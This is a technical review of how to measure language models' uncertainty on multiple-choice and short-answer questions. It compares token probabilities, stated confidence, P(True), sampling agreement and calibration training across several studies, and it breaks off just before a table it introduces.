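Müller and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's finding holds more widely. They used five base models, seven instruction-tuned models and six reasoning models from Mistral, Meta, Qwen, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, all with public weights and 8 billion to 120 billion parameters. They left out the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B because the option letters did not appear among its 20 most probable tokens.

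The 25,316 questions came from four sources: MMLU, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, school science questions from ARC, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to resist simple lookup. Each prompt included three solved examples, and software restricted the final reply to a letter from A to D. Reasoning models wrote out their reasoning before giving a letter. Confidence was the probability of the most probable letter.

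Instruction tuning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by amounts that varied between models. The calibration plots showed a more consistent pattern of models putting nearly all their probability on one option, which the researchers call polarisation. In most families, the answers of instruction-tuned models were concentrated in the highest confidence bin, while those of their base versions were more spread out. Some Mistral models were exceptions. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner had reported the same effect in 2024 on a narrow prediction task with two possible answers.

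Polarisation differs from overconfidence, since a polarised model may still be right as often as its probabilities imply. It is a problem in practice because it gives doubtful and clear questions nearly the same score.

ECE was also higher on GSM8K and GPQA than on MMLU. Müller and colleagues conclude that label probabilities are reliable when a question requires recalling facts but overconfident when it requires reasoning. Part of the increase may instead come from lower accuracy, since a polarised model's ECE rises whenever its accuracy falls, and GPQA was chosen for its difficulty.

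It is less certain how much information polarisation destroys. Suppose training only sharpened the probabilities, for example by raising each one to the sixth power and rescaling them to add up to 1. The doubtful question's 0.55 and 0.30 would become 0.97 and 0.03, but reversing the calculation would recover the original values. Adjusting a model's temperature does this kind of reversal. Müller and colleagues argue that it would not work here, because the gaps between options have grown so large that the remaining differences are mostly noise, but they did not run the experiment at other temperatures to test this.

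### Differences between reasoning models

Results for the reasoning models differed by provider. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral were polarised. The reasoning models from DeepSeek and Qwen were less polarised and better calibrated, and Müller and colleagues suggest that these models compare several options instead of selecting one early. One DeepSeek model was built on Llama and the other on Qwen, which supports the idea that the provider's training matters more than the underlying model. This remains a hypothesis, however, because there were only six reasoning models from four providers.

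The result for Magistral is harder to interpret because its reasoning rarely ended on its own. The researchers cut it off at 4,096 tokens, added a sentence saying that the model should now choose a letter, and read the probabilities from the next token. The other reasoning models could use up to 10,240 tokens and usually finished on their own. Magistral's probabilities may therefore reflect the interruption as well as its training.

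Reasoning also changes what a label probability measures. Once the text has concluded that the answer is B, the letter B is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the reasoning was. The overall probability of B averages over all the chains of reasoning r that the model might have written:

P(B | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) × P(B | r, x)

If half of a model's reasoning chains lead to B and half to C, and the model assigns 0.99 to the conclusion after each chain, the overall probability of B is about 0.5. But the label probability read after a single chain is 0.99. The uncertainty comes from which chain the model samples, so researchers have to sample several to detect it.

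### Qwen3 before and after post-training

A different study seems to contradict these results. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared token probabilities with two forms of stated confidence across 80 models. They conclude that post-training, the further training that follows base training, improved both ECE and AUROC for all three methods in the Qwen3 family. Their full results support this for stated percentages but only partly for token probabilities:

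| Qwen3 model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | AUROC, base | AUROC, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.546 | 0.579 | 0.575 | 0.570 |
| 1.7B | 0.435 | 0.539 | 0.560 | 0.616 |
| 4B | 0.324 | 0.418 | 0.573 | 0.654 |
| 8B | 0.310 | 0.363 | 0.565 | 0.572 |
| 14B | 0.270 | 0.292 | 0.595 | 0.700 |
| 30B-A3B | 0.253 | 0.269 | 0.558 | 0.733 |

ECE worsened in all six pairs, which agrees with the calibration results of Müller and colleagues, while AUROC improved in five. The figures also suggest that the probabilities rose. The 4B model's accuracy barely changed, from 52.6% to 52.9%, but if its confidence was too high in every bin, the ECE figures imply that its average confidence rose from about 0.85 to 0.95.

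The two studies measured different quantities, however. Müller and colleagues used the probability of one letter, while Tao and colleagues used the inverse of perplexity over the whole response, which contained a short explanation, the letter and a stated confidence. The letter was one of many tokens averaged in this score, so the score depended mostly on how predictable the explanation was. A post-trained model could therefore do better on it without any change in the information carried by its option letters.

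The prompts and the questions also differed. Tao and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options, and asked for a fixed format without giving solved examples. They dropped responses that did not follow the format, an average of 17% across models and methods, so the two versions of a model may not have been graded on the same questions. The base models' AUROC may also be lower partly because they handled this kind of prompt poorly.

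A fairer test would compute both scores from the same responses and report ECE and AUROC for each. Until then, the results are compatible, because post-training can make probabilities too high while improving how well a whole response's average probability ranks right answers above wrong ones.

### From probabilities to sets of options

Label probabilities can also produce a set of plausible options instead of a single confidence score. *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023) applied conformal prediction, a statistical method that builds sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used the same method in a benchmark of five tasks with 10,000 questions each. Each question has six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above", so that a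 model's choice of letter could indicate doubt.

The simpler of their two procedures gives each option a score of one minus its probability. The researchers use half the questions to find a threshold that about 90% of the correct options' scores do not exceed. For each remaining question, the prediction set contains every option whose score is at or below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the set for the doubtful question above would contain the options with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30, and the set for the clear question would contain only the option with a probability of 0.97.

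The sets contain the right answer about 90% of the time on average, provided the two halves of the data come from the same distribution. This holds even if the probabilities are poor, but the sets then have to be larger. Ye and colleagues therefore use the average set size to measure a model's uncertainty. The benchmark ranks models and provides little evidence about which scoring method is best. A small comparison of methods that all use the same probabilities, run on one model, InternLM-7B, gave average ECEs of 8.35% for conformal prediction, 8.46% for entropy and 8.61% for the highest option probability.

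The paper emphasises that more accurate models can be more uncertain. When choosing replies in a dialogue, InternLM-7B was right 43.7% of the time and MPT-7B 24.4%, yet InternLM-7B's sets were slightly larger, averaging 3.63 options to MPT-7B's 3.59. Such reversals are exceptions; averaged over the five tasks, the six most accurate models also had the six smallest sets, in the same order.

Set sizes also grew after instruction tuning. With the same prompt format, the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and 13B were more accurate than the base versions but needed larger sets. Polarisation can explain this, even though it makes a model look more certain. When a polarised model is wrong, it gives the correct option almost no probability. If that happens on more than a tenth of the questions, the threshold has to rise until the sets include very improbable options. At a threshold of 0.99, the set for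 the clear question would contain all four options.

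## Confidence the model states in words or numbers

A user can ask a model to state its confidence in an answer instead of reading the model's probabilities. Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced this kind of stated confidence in 2022 with a model they had trained to produce it, and other researchers soon tried to get it with a prompt alone. For example, a user might write, "Name the capital of Australia, and give the probability from 0 to 1 that your answer is correct," and the model might reply, "Canberra. Probability: 0.95."

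The confidence a model states need not match the probability it assigns to the token "Canberra". Stated confidence can therefore exclude uncertainty about phrasing, but it can also reflect habitual wording and have little relation to whether the answer is right.

### Ways of asking

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models to state their confidence either with the answer or in a second turn. They used three sets of free-text questions: TriviaQA, SciQ, which contains science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT-3.5 under several of their prompts.

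| What the model gives | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess and a number, same turn | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Four guesses and numbers, same turn | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| One guess, then a number in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Four guesses, then numbers in a second turn | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.270 |
| Reasoning and one guess, then a number in a second turn | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
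| One guess and a phrase, values from a survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| One guess and a phrase, values fitted to accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

When the model gave a single guess, asking for its confidence in the same turn improved calibration on all three datasets. Asking for four guesses helped more. The idea comes from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering alternatives, and a model that has to divide its confidence among four answers has less left for the first. A stricter version, called a verbalised probability distribution, adds the option "None of the above" and requires the numbers to sum to 1. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) includes this version.

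A second turn can also happen in a new conversation, where the model sees the answer but not the exchange that produced it. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tried this because people often find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. This method gave the most consistent improvement on GPT-4, while asking for several guesses worked best on GPT-3.5.

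Having a model reason before it answers improves its accuracy more than its confidence estimates. When Xiong and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 28% to 80% and ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.10. ECE fell because the model was right more often while remaining as confident as before. But AUROC also fell, from 0.65 to 0.55, so its confidence was less useful for finding the remaining errors. The researchers also had the model rate its confidence in each reasoning step and multiplied the ratings. This lowers overall confidence, since five steps rated 0.95 give 0.77. On GSM8K, ECE rose to 0.22, possibly because the method lowered confidence too far, and AUROC recovered only to 0.60.

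Small changes in a prompt's wording also affect how reliable the stated confidence is. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024) compared 17 prompts on 11 models and 10 datasets. For models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, defining the score as the probability that the answer is correct helped most, and more elaborate prompts made the scores less reliable. Larger models benefited from more elaborate prompts. The best prompt for them combined that definition with a note on possible sources of uncertainty and five examples, and it reached an ECE of about 0.07. When given examples, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, often copied its confidence from one of them.

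### Chosen phrases and ordinary hedging

Papers use "linguistic confidence" in two senses. In the first, the prompt lists phrases from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", the model picks one, and the researchers convert it to a number. Tian and colleagues converted the phrases in two ways. One used the values that 123 people had given such phrases in a social media survey. The other used held-out questions to measure how often the model was right when it chose each phrase. On SciQ, the fitted values cut GPT-3.5's ECE from 0.166 to 0.064. These values correct for a model that says "almost certain" too often, but fitting them, like isotonic rescaling, requires answers already marked right or wrong.

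The model can also answer in its own words, while another model judges how decisive the answer sounds. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply that calls Obama an American politician, "possibly born in 1961". The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, splits the reply into two claims and gives each a decisiveness score between 0 and 1. The hedged claim about the birth year should score lower.

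The result depends on the judge as well as on the model under test. On 300 short answers with inserted hedges, the judge's scores correlated at 0.67 with human ratings of the same hedges. With a scoring set-up from earlier work, the correlation was 0.21, so a comparison using that set-up would have measured mostly noise.

*MetaFaith* grades hedging by comparing how decisively a model states each claim with the share of 20 further replies that support it, without checking whether the claim is true. A model that firmly repeats the same false claim every time therefore gets a perfect score. The paper reports that models mostly fail even this test unless given special prompts, and that methods for calibrating confidence to accuracy can worsen the match between decisiveness and consistency.

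Wang and Zhang define linguistic confidence as hedging that occurs naturally in a reply, but the method they test uses a fixed set of expressions, each with an assigned value. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence about hedging scored by a judge, which Tao and colleagues used on MMLU-Pro.

### P(True)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, proposed P(True) as a way for models to evaluate their own free-text answers. When a follow-up prompt offers the options (A) true and (B) false, the score is the probability the model assigns to the letter A.

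The P(True) prompt is like those for verbalised confidence, but the score is the probability the model assigns to the label "A", which the reply does not show. Under greedy decoding, a model replies "A" whether that probability is 0.55 or 0.95. P(True) can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas stated percentages are usually round numbers. It has the same weaknesses as other label probabilities, including preferences for particular letters and a shift towards 0 or 1 after instruction tuning.

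The Anthropic paper found encouraging calibration, which improved with model size. Results were also better when the model saw several of its other answers before judging one. Tian and colleagues had less success with GPT-3.5. They had no access to its token probabilities, so they estimated P(True) by sampling the reply repeatedly. The ECE of P(True) was 0.164 on TriviaQA, 0.312 on SciQ and 0.470 on TruthfulQA, well above the ECE when the model gave one guess and a confidence number in the same turn.

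### Two early comparisons with probabilities

Two papers from 2023 reached conclusions that seemed to conflict. Tian and colleagues studied GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat, all trained with human feedback (people's preferences between replies). They concluded that these models' stated confidence is usually better calibrated than their probabilities, often with half the ECE.

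The paper's "probabilities", however, came from ten sampled answers to each question. The score was the share of samples that gave the most common answer, so it is a sampling-based measure. The Claude models ran with a default setting that leaves out the least probable tokens at each step, which would tend to make their samples agree too much. The paper is good evidence that stated confidence can be better calibrated than agreement among ten samples, but much weaker evidence about token probabilities.

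Their tables also show that stated confidence had a clearer advantage in calibration than in ranking. When the model gave one guess and a number in the same turn, stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. After the researchers rescaled both scores on held-out answers, it had the lower ECE in all 15. But it had the larger area under the accuracy-rejection curve in only 8 of the 15, and in none of the three for Claude 1. That area also depends on how many answers are right, and the two methods did not always choose the same answer, so neither method clearly ranked answers better.

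Xiong and colleagues were more pessimistic after asking five models for an answer and a confidence on eight datasets, which included arithmetic, commonsense questions and professional law. Average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4. Average AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.63, so even the best model's stated confidence was not far above chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

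The same paper compared stated confidence with token probabilities, but only on GPT-3. Its abstract describes the advantage of probabilities as narrow, "0.522 to 0.605 in AUROC". With a prompt for several guesses, stated confidence averaged 0.54 over five datasets, and three scores built from token probabilities averaged 0.60 to 0.62. With a prompt for reasoning, stated confidence averaged 0.50 and the probability scores averaged 0.55 to 0.56. Chance is 0.5, so under the second prompt stated confidence had almost no ability to rank answers, and the probabilities had a little.

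Part of the disagreement between the papers comes from their prompts. Yang and colleagues ran a prompt from each paper on the same models and datasets, and the one from Tian and colleagues gave better-calibrated scores, especially on large models. The difficulty of the questions probably matters as well. In the same tests, average accuracy varied from about 50% to 90% between datasets while confidence stayed high, so a paper that uses harder questions will find more overconfidence. The two papers also compared stated confidence with different measures, on different models, so their findings about which score is better don't contradict each other.

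### Why the numbers bunch together

Xiong and colleagues found that most stated confidences lay between 80% and 100%, usually at multiples of five. They suggest that models imitate people, who often say they are 90% or 95% sure but rarely 83%. This explanation fits the pattern, but they did not test it, for example by changing the training text.

Decoding may add to the effect. Suppose that on one question a model assigns probabilities of 0.20, 0.45 and 0.35 to the confidence scores "80", "90" and "95", and on another it assigns 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. Greedy decoding outputs "90" both times, although the probability-weighted average is 89.75 on the first question and 87.5 on the second.

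Bunching limits discrimination because tied answers cannot be ranked. Suppose a model states 95% confidence for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, and 90% confidence for the rest. Its AUROC is 0.55, which is 0.18 for correctly ordered pairs of right and wrong answers plus half of 0.74 for tied pairs. In the extreme case, GPT-4 with reasoning on GSM8K was right 93.6% of the time and stated 100% confidence for every answer. Its ECE was only 0.064, but a user could not have used its stated confidence to identify errors.

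It is unclear how far instructions can change these habits. When Xiong and colleagues told a 2023 version of ChatGPT to be "confident" or "cautious", the distribution of its confidences hardly changed. Instructions had too strong an effect on a newer model, GPT-5-mini, when Wang and Zhang tested SteerConf. This method repeats a question under prompts that call for more or less confidence and combines the replies. On the conversational questions of CoQA, the model answered 96.4% correctly, but the method's ECE was 0.44. Wang and Zhang attributed this to the most cautious prompt, which made the model systematically underconfident.

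### Asking once and asking five times

Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only a model's text. They tested the methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, using 500 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA, CoQA and HotpotQA required free-text answers, which GPT-5.1 marked. HotpotQA's questions require combining several facts. For TruthfulQA, they used the multiple-choice form. All the models reasoned before answering.

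For stated confidence, they asked each question once at a low temperature, and then five times at a temperature of 1.0. In the second case they grouped answers with the same meaning, averaged the confidences by group and kept the answer with the highest average. These are the averages over the four models and the three free-text datasets:

| What the model states | AUROC, asked once | AUROC, asked five times | ECE, asked once | ECE, asked five times |
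|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with a number | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Two answers with numbers | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| A distribution over answers | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| A phrase | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Asking five times raised AUROC in 45 of the 48 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA it also improved both averages for all four prompts. The repeated score was therefore better on average. Wang and Zhang also describe it as more stable, but they did not repeat the whole procedure to see how much each score varies.

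Some of the gain probably comes from agreement between the answers, which can't be measured from a single reply. Agreement doesn't explain all of it, because the best method that used only the agreement between five samples had an average AUROC of 0.78, lower than any of the repeated scores in the table. A distribution over answers scored almost as high (0.77) from a single reply, with about a fifth of the compute.

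Repetition can also harm calibration when a model is nearly always right. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini, prompted for one answer and a numerical confidence, had an ECE of 0.01 when asked once and 0.11 when asked five times. This is probably because one stray answer among five pulls the average confidence well below the accuracy of about 95%. Taking more samples does not reliably help. In a test on Qwen3-4B, the AUROC of stated confidence fluctuated as the number of samples grew, while the AUROC of the agreement measures generally rose.

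The study excludes all methods that need token probabilities, so it cannot show whether five stated confidences are better than one reading of those probabilities.

### Training models to report confidence

Prompts can only draw on what a model already does, so several groups have tried to train the skill. A common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. In 2025 Damani and colleagues used a reward based on the Brier score. If u is the stated probability that the answer is wrong, and w is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the reward is:

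R = 1 − (u − w)²

As with the Brier score itself, honest statements of confidence do best on average. But the signal is noisy because each answer is marked only right or wrong. An answer with a 70% chance of being right usually counts as fully right and otherwise as fully wrong.

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, replaced the mark with a graded target. They sampled several answers to each training question and measured how widely their meanings spread. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that turns this spread into a probability of error, using answers already marked right or wrong. The reward depends on the distance between the stated uncertainty u and this target t:

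R = 1 − max(0.05, |u − t|)

Any stated confidence within 0.05 of the target earns the full reward of 0.95. The model learns to predict in one reply a value that would otherwise take many samples to estimate. It receives a finished answer, reasons about its uncertainty and then states a number, so the training does not alter the answers.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They tested it on new questions from both datasets and on GSM8K, which they had not used in training.

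| Model | ECE, trained datasets | AUROC, trained datasets | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| No extra training, with reasoning | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Graded target | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

Both rewards greatly improved discrimination over the untrained model with reasoning on the kinds of question used in training, but only about a third of that gain carried over to GSM8K. Calibration carried over with the graded target but not with the Brier reward, which left the model worse calibrated on GSM8K than the untrained model with reasoning. The Anthropic paper reported a similar problem in 2022 with models trained to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they knew it. The skill partly transferred to new tasks, but its calibration did not transfer well.

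The comparison between the two rewards does not fully test the method by Damani and colleagues, who updated all the model's weights. Jenane and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and kept the answers fixed. The low ECE on GSM8K shows mainly that the model's confidence came down to about the right level for these problems. With an AUROC of 0.67, the model still often failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. The result comes from one model of 7 billion parameters and one new dataset, so it does not show whether the same would happen with other models or datasets.

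## Evidence that probabilities beat stated confidence on multiple choice

Vashurin and colleagues, who built the LM-Polygraph benchmark, state most clearly that information-based measures work best on multiple-choice questions. They recommend such measures for short answers and call MSP, perplexity and claim-conditioned probability (CCP) "substantially superior" for multiple-choice questions. In their view, methods that ask a model about itself mostly perform poorly, and stated confidence may be reasonable only for large models such as GPT-4o-mini.

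The researchers' own results are more mixed than this summary suggests. MSP and CCP ranked multiple-choice answers best on two base models. On three instruction-tuned models, stated confidence matched or beat every other method tested, but those methods did not include token probabilities.

### The design of LM-Polygraph

LM-Polygraph is a software library of nearly 30 uncertainty methods that lets researchers run many of them under the same conditions. Its benchmark covers eleven tasks, including translation, summarisation and fact-checking generated biographies. Four of its datasets consist of questions, and of these only MMLU is multiple choice.

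The researchers used up to 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, so at most 5,700 in all. They marked each answer right or wrong and graded the scores by prediction rejection ratio (PRR) for rejection rates up to 50%. A PRR of 0 is no better than rejecting answers at random. They ran two separate sets of tests:

| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Stable LM 2 12B, Mistral 7B v0.2 | Chat versions of both, GPT-4o-mini |
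| Prompt | Solved examples, then a question to complete | Instructions |
| Token probabilities | Tested | Not tested |
| Stated confidence | Not tested | Tested, with prompts from Tian and colleagues |
| Agreement between samples | Tested | Tested |
| P(True) | Read from the probabilities | Share of "True" replies when asked repeatedly |

No model appears in both columns, so the benchmark contains no direct comparison between a token probability and a stated confidence.

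### Results on base models

These are the PRRs of ten of the methods on MMLU, with margins of about 0.01:

| Method | What it uses | Stable LM 2 12B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Probabilities | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| CCP | Probabilities | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Perplexity | Probabilities | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Mean token entropy | Probabilities | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Rényi divergence | Probabilities | 0.41 | 0.00 |
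| Semantic entropy | Samples and their probabilities | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| DegMat | Text of samples | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Lexical similarity | Text of samples | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Internal states | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| P(True) | Self-assessment | −0.29 | 0.07 |

MSP had the highest PRR on Stable LM and came 0.01 behind CCP on Mistral. DegMat, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, was the best measure that uses only text. MSP scored 0.17 higher than DegMat on Stable LM but only 0.06 higher on Mistral, so "substantially superior" describes the Stable LM result better than the Mistral one. MSP also needs only one answer, while DegMat needs several, so MSP would be the more practical choice even if their scores were equal.

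Some information-based measures were nearly useless on some models. Mean token entropy scored only 0.08 on Stable LM, perhaps because some replies continued past the answer letter. Rényi divergence, which measures how far each token's distribution lies from an even spread over the vocabulary, scored 0.00 on Mistral. The advantage over stated confidence therefore holds for MSP and CCP, but less reliably for other information-based measures.

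Vashurin and colleagues attribute the weaker results of sampling to the format, because a model that has to pick from a few options in a very short reply produces little diversity. Semantic entropy is designed to ignore differences in wording, which is no advantage when the answers are single letters. A simpler measure that averages the negative log probabilities of the samples, without grouping them by meaning, scored 0.17 and 0.35, so grouping does not seem to have caused the weakness.

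Stable LM scored −0.29 with P(True), which model size alone doesn't explain. The researchers suggest that the models were too small to assess their own answers, but that should have produced a score of about 0. Stable LM must have tended to give "True" a higher probability after its wrong answers than after its right ones, which suggests a bias in how it responded to the prompt. Size may still matter, because according to Vashurin and colleagues, the Anthropic paper that proposed P(True) found that it outperformed MSP on a variety of tasks for models with at least 70 billion parameters.

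P(True) was also the only self-assessment method in the base-model tests. The model never stated its confidence in these tests, so the poor results of P(True) are not evidence about stated confidence.

### Results on instruction-tuned models

The comparison on the instruction-tuned models covers six ways of asking for confidence and measures that need only sampled text. "Answer frequency" is the share of samples that give the most common answer. The last row shows the agreement measure that did best on all three models, a continuous estimate of how many different meanings the samples contain. The figures are again PRRs on MMLU.

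| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Mistral 7B Instruct | Stable LM 2 12B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess and a number, same turn | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Several guesses and numbers, same turn | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| One guess, number in a second turn | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Several guesses, numbers in a second turn | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Reasoning and a guess, number in a second turn | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
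| One guess and a phrase | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| P(True), estimated by repetition | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Answer frequency | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Number of meanings | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

On GPT-4o-mini, all five prompts that asked for a numerical confidence beat every sampling-based measure. On Mistral, three of the five did. On Stable LM, the best stated confidence only tied with the best agreement measure. The same models gave the opposite result on the benchmark's free-text datasets, CoQA and TriviaQA, where agreement between samples did better than stated confidence.

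No prompt was best on all three models. Asking for one guess, then for a number in a second turn, gave 0.39 on GPT-4o-mini but only 0.08 on Stable LM. A developer who chose a prompt in advance could therefore have got a much worse result than the best figure in each column.

The change of model and prompt could account for the whole difference between the base Mistral model's 0.47 for MSP and the 0.34 of the best stated confidence on the instruction-tuned version. Lexical similarity, which measures how far the samples overlap in wording, fell at least as much between the two versions, from 0.40 to 0.23. On Stable LM it fell from 0.34 to 0.15.

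Answer frequency is a poor substitute for the missing probabilities. Vashurin and colleagues describe it as a black-box approximation of MSP, but the base-model results suggest that such approximations lose information. MSP beat lexical similarity by 0.07 on Mistral and by 0.18 on Stable LM. If the same margins held after instruction tuning, MSP would score about 0.30 on Mistral Instruct, below the 0.34 of the best stated-confidence method, and about 0.33 on Stable LM Chat, above the best method's 0.23. These estimates are rough because instruction tuning changes the probabilities, but they show that MSP could score higher or lower than stated confidence on instruction-tuned models.

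The researchers could have run that comparison, because Mistral and Stable LM have public weights and OpenAI's API can return token probabilities. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), a study of ChatGPT's ratings of research, notes that users can request the probabilities of the most probable tokens, while Google's Gemini did not offer this when the study appeared.

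### The argument for probabilities

A common argument for probabilities is that one token can hold the whole answer. If a model replies with a single letter, the letter's probability is the answer's probability, and length and wording don't distort it. In practice, the reply may continue past the letter, as some of Stable LM's apparently did. Even when the reply is one letter, its probability can reflect a preference for "A" or, if the model has already written out its reasoning, only the conclusion it reached there.

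The argument continues that sampling only re-estimates a distribution that the model has already computed. Suppose the model gives its preferred letter a probability p. The share of k samples that choose this letter estimates p with a standard error of:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / k)

Suppose a model chooses its top answer with probability 0.9 on one question and 0.99 on another. Estimating the first probability from ten samples gives a standard error of about 0.09. All ten samples agree 35% of the time on the first question and 90% of the time on the second, so sampling often gives both questions the same score. Reading the model's probabilities once distinguishes them exactly.

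This reasoning assumes that the model answers immediately. If it writes out its reasoning first, several samples can reveal doubt that a single reading of the letter's probability misses. The comparison with sampling also doesn't settle how probabilities compare with stated confidence. On GPT-4o-mini, stated confidence beat answer frequency, so it must have contained some information that answer frequency lacked. The letter's exact probability may also have contained that information, or it may have come from elsewhere, such as the extra guesses. Determining which would require a test with the true probabilities.

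Supporters of probabilities also point out that stated confidence is coarse and inflated. Inflation alone doesn't affect AUROC or PRR, which depend only on the order of the answers. Coarseness is more harmful because it produces ties, but answer frequency is coarse too, since ten samples can give at most ten different values. A better prompt can improve stated confidence. Asking for several guesses in the same turn raised PRR from 0.12 to 0.23 on Stable LM Chat, although it lowered PRR from 0.29 to 0.26 on Mistral Instruct.

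The probabilities of instruction-tuned models have a similar defect, because polarisation pushes them towards 0 or 1. But they still preserve small differences that round percentages can hide, such as that between 0.99 and 0.999, so they can rank answers more finely. This helps only if those differences are related to which answers are right.

### Ranking by the probabilities of chat models

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested whether chat models' probabilities predict which of their answers are correct. They used 14 models, including Llama, Mistral and Falcon models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The models answered 21,407 questions from five multiple-choice datasets: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. They did so under two differently worded prompts, with no solved examples and no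 reasoning.

The confidence for each reply was the probability of the token that gave the chosen letter, so any text after the letter did not affect it. Replies in which no answer could be found, only 0.3% of cases, were marked wrong and given a confidence of zero.

Most of the models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not reliably better calibrated. Across the 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a group. Accuracy and AUROC, in contrast, had a correlation of 0.83. These are averages for seven of the models over all datasets and prompts:

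| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

The models' probabilities ranged from almost useless for finding errors in the weakest model to very useful in the strongest. Accuracy does not fully explain this difference, because Mixtral answered more questions correctly than Llama 3 8B but had a much lower AUROC. Something else about the models, perhaps their later training, also matters.

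Müller and colleagues argued that the differences left between a polarised model's probabilities are mostly noise. GPT-4 Turbo's AUROC of 0.855 suggests that this is not true in general, although the two studies tested different models. Plaut and colleagues concluded that training for chat distorts the information about uncertainty but does not erase it. They did not test the base versions of their models, so they could not measure how much of this information the training removed.

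The probabilities worked least well on WinoGrande, where a model has to decide which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Average AUROC was 0.579, compared with 0.678 on HellaSwag, although accuracy was similar on both datasets, at 59.3% and 58.3%. The researchers suggest that WinoGrande's questions are designed to trick models.

Those accuracies mean different things, though, because WinoGrande has two options and HellaSwag has four. Suppose a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest at random. To reach 59.3% with two options, it needs to know about 19% of the answers, and most of its right answers are lucky guesses. No score could separate these from unlucky guesses, so even one that perfectly identified the known answers would have an AUROC of 0.66. To reach 58.3% with four options, the model has to know about 44% of the answers, and the best possible AUROC is 0.88.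 At similar accuracy, datasets with fewer options therefore limit any uncertainty score to a lower AUROC.

The researchers also tried the probabilities in a system that could decline to answer. A right answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost two points. They used only 20 marked questions to choose each model's threshold for answering. Per 100 questions, the score of Llama 3 8B rose from −24.3 to 10.3, that of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.7 to 27.0, and that of GPT-4 Turbo from 60.0 to 65.2. With a one-point penalty, the gains were smaller, and Llama 3 70B did not improve.

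Plaut and colleagues found strong evidence that the probabilities of good chat models can rank multiple-choice answers. They did not ask the models for their confidence, so the study cannot show whether stated confidence would rank the answers better or worse.

### Both scores on one model

Hobelsberger and colleagues tested both kinds of score on one model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. None of their four datasets has lettered options, but BoolQ comes close because each answer is a single "yes" or "no". The table gives the AUROC of each score. For repeated confidence, the model produced five answers either in a single reply or in five separate replies, and the table shows the better result.

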